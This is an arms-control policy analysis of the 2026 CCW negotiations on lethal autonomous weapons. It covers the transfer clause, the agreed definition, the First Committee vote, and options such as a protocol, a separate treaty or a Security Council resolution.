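The transfer clause probably survived as paragraph 34 of the report that the experts adopted on 4 September. The main evidence is in the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), where the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to keep the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft. The December text also starts its rules with four prohibitions, and the transfer clause is the fourth. The ICRC's description of paragraph 32 matches the second, so the transfer clause is likely paragraph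 34. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, Australia accepted paragraph 34 during the final session on the basis that later negotiations would set out exceptions for countermeasures. Of the four prohibitions, only the transfer clause has such an exception.

Even if the clause survived, it may not have changed anyone's obligations. Shortly before the report was finished, Turkey said that the paragraphs containing "must", including paragraph 34, only reflected duties that each state already had. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Turkey makes the Kargu-2, and an investigator would need that kind of information to find out what such a drone's software could do.

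The definition the experts agreed on could help more with transfers. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. Before the group adopted it, the chair explained that a system's capability mattered, not its purpose or main function. On that reading, a Kargu-2 with a working autonomous mode would probably have counted as an autonomous weapon when Turkey shipped it, and investigators would not need to find out which mode a Libyan fighter later selected.

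But the definition has an exception for attacks in which people have chosen the time and a specific target. The chair said a particular formation the attackers identified could count as a specific target, but a category such as "tanks" could not. A supplier can't know whether a militia will use the drone against a specific target or a category, so the exception would let the supplier argue that the weapon was not autonomous.

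The definition may also cover systems made of several machines. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", whereas the agreed text requires only that they operate together. The chair thought the change made no real difference. If Sari is right that it does, a laptop that picks targets for several drones could be part of an autonomous weapon, which would remove one of the easier ways to evade a ban. Sari worries that the definition is too broad, and that a sensor with many other uses might count as part of a weapon because it could contribute to an attack.

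Russia, the United States and other countries got widely supported passages changed or removed, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Earlier versions referred to all international law, but the final text refers only to humanitarian law, which makes it less useful against the gangs that worry Caribbean governments. The experts also removed a reference to traceability. If that reference had led developers to record how a system chose its targets, investigators might have used the records to settle a dispute like the one over the Kargu-2.

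The ICRC's August paper warns about armed groups more clearly than any text the states agreed. It says groups could acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that such weapons could spread beyond wars to criminals and terrorists. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference, Anews reports. The ICRC wants to ban developing and using these weapons. Its proposed wording doesn't mention transfers, but if the states that can make the weapons accepted the ban, there would be far fewer weapons to pass on.

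### The vote in October and the conference in November

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

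The ICRC cites the 163 votes as a mandate that governments should carry out. The votes show wide support for negotiating, but not all of those countries belong to the CCW, and voting for negotiations doesn't commit a government to a particular ban. Other counts are lower. Human Rights Watch found 76 countries ready to negotiate in September, 70 of them CCW members, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty at the November conference.

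The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but against those in 2025 and 2026. In a paper for the conference, it argued for a non-binding text because governments could apply it immediately and revise it as the technology changed. It also argued that properly used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

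Russia and Israel opposed the proposed move to binding rules, according to a Reuters report in Khaama Press. Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough. China supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper, but defined them narrowly as weapons that nobody can stop once launched and that learn in ways beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such weapons, so China could vote to ban them without giving up much.

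Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol drafted within a year. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of discussing them all again. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents many less advanced states, also wanted a binding agreement. Another proposal in the conference papers allowed two years for drafting.

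| Proposal or decision | Type of instrument | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another conference proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | Left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Its members could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the governments settled on "develop", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed by Yeni Şafak. The experts now have until 2028 to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. They too must agree by consensus, so any member that opposes a binding protocol can block a recommendation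 for one.

A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The new task goes further than the old one because the experts must now write a whole text, not just its elements. The American proposal to take until the end of 2029 also failed. But no one has to start negotiating a treaty, which is probably what mattered most to the United States.

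Published accounts of the new mandate do not mention transfers, theft or armed groups. The experts are to specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and what would help states comply with it. They will also consider whether that law needs developing, so a government concerned about transfers could propose a clause on them. Since the conference approved the September elements, the experts can also build on paragraph 34. They could keep it as it is, but adding a rule about who may receive an autonomous weapon would do much more to limit the spread.

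### A protocol, a separate treaty or a Security Council resolution

The CCW already has a model for such a rule. Under the 1996 mines protocol, states may transfer mines only to other states or authorised state agencies. The 1995 laser protocol forbids transferring blinding lasers to anyone. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Turkey have accepted both. A clause for autonomous weapons could copy the mines wording, which would ban an intelligence officer from giving one to a militia, even if the militia meant to use it lawfully.

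But any of those five countries could block a protocol on autonomous weapons, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The laser protocol, for example, had 111 members in May 2026. Iran and North Korea don't belong to the CCW, so a protocol would leave out two of the governments that people worry about most. If the experts produce the non-binding text that Washington wants, it could include a clause on recipients as a recommended practice. Washington might accept that more readily, but a sponsor could ignore it without breaking the law.

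Supporters of a treaty could instead leave the CCW, as campaigners against anti-personnel mines did. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, as a possible forum if the consensus talks fail. A treaty could forbid transfers of autonomous weapons to any armed group and to governments under UN sanctions.

A ban on autonomous weapons might stop some governments from supplying them without stopping militias from converting farmers' drones. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines seems to have had a similar effect. Its members may not transfer those mines to anyone. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the open trade in anti-personnel mines between states nearly disappeared, so the norm seems to have affected some governments outside the treaty too. That norm has since weakened. The United States sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and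 five European countries bordering Russia have withdrawn from the treaty. Armed groups, meanwhile, went on making mines from fertiliser and scrap.

Like Resolution 1540, a Security Council resolution on military AI could bind every UN member within weeks, including Iran and North Korea, if no permanent member vetoed it. In 2017 the Council already unanimously condemned the flow of weapons, including drones and their parts, to the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their affiliates. A new resolution could name autonomous weapons and target recognition software, and would probably pass most easily if it covered only groups already on the Council's terrorist list. That list includes JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, but not the Houthis or Hezbollah.

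A new ban on deliveries would add little for those two groups, because the Council has already forbidden states to arm the Houthis, or anyone in Lebanon without the Lebanese government's consent. Turkey also sent the Kargu-2 to Libya despite a UN embargo. Binding duties have existed in some of the most important cases, but governments have broken them and faced consequences they could tolerate. The Council could still help by stating that its embargoes cover AI models and software updates as well as hardware, so that a sponsor could not legally send the targeting software separately.

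No government seems to have proposed such a resolution in 2026. The states that most want rules on autonomous weapons have focused on a treaty that would also bind the great powers. The United States and Russia would more easily accept a resolution about terrorists because it would not limit their own weapons. Treaty supporters might see it as a poor substitute for the same reason.
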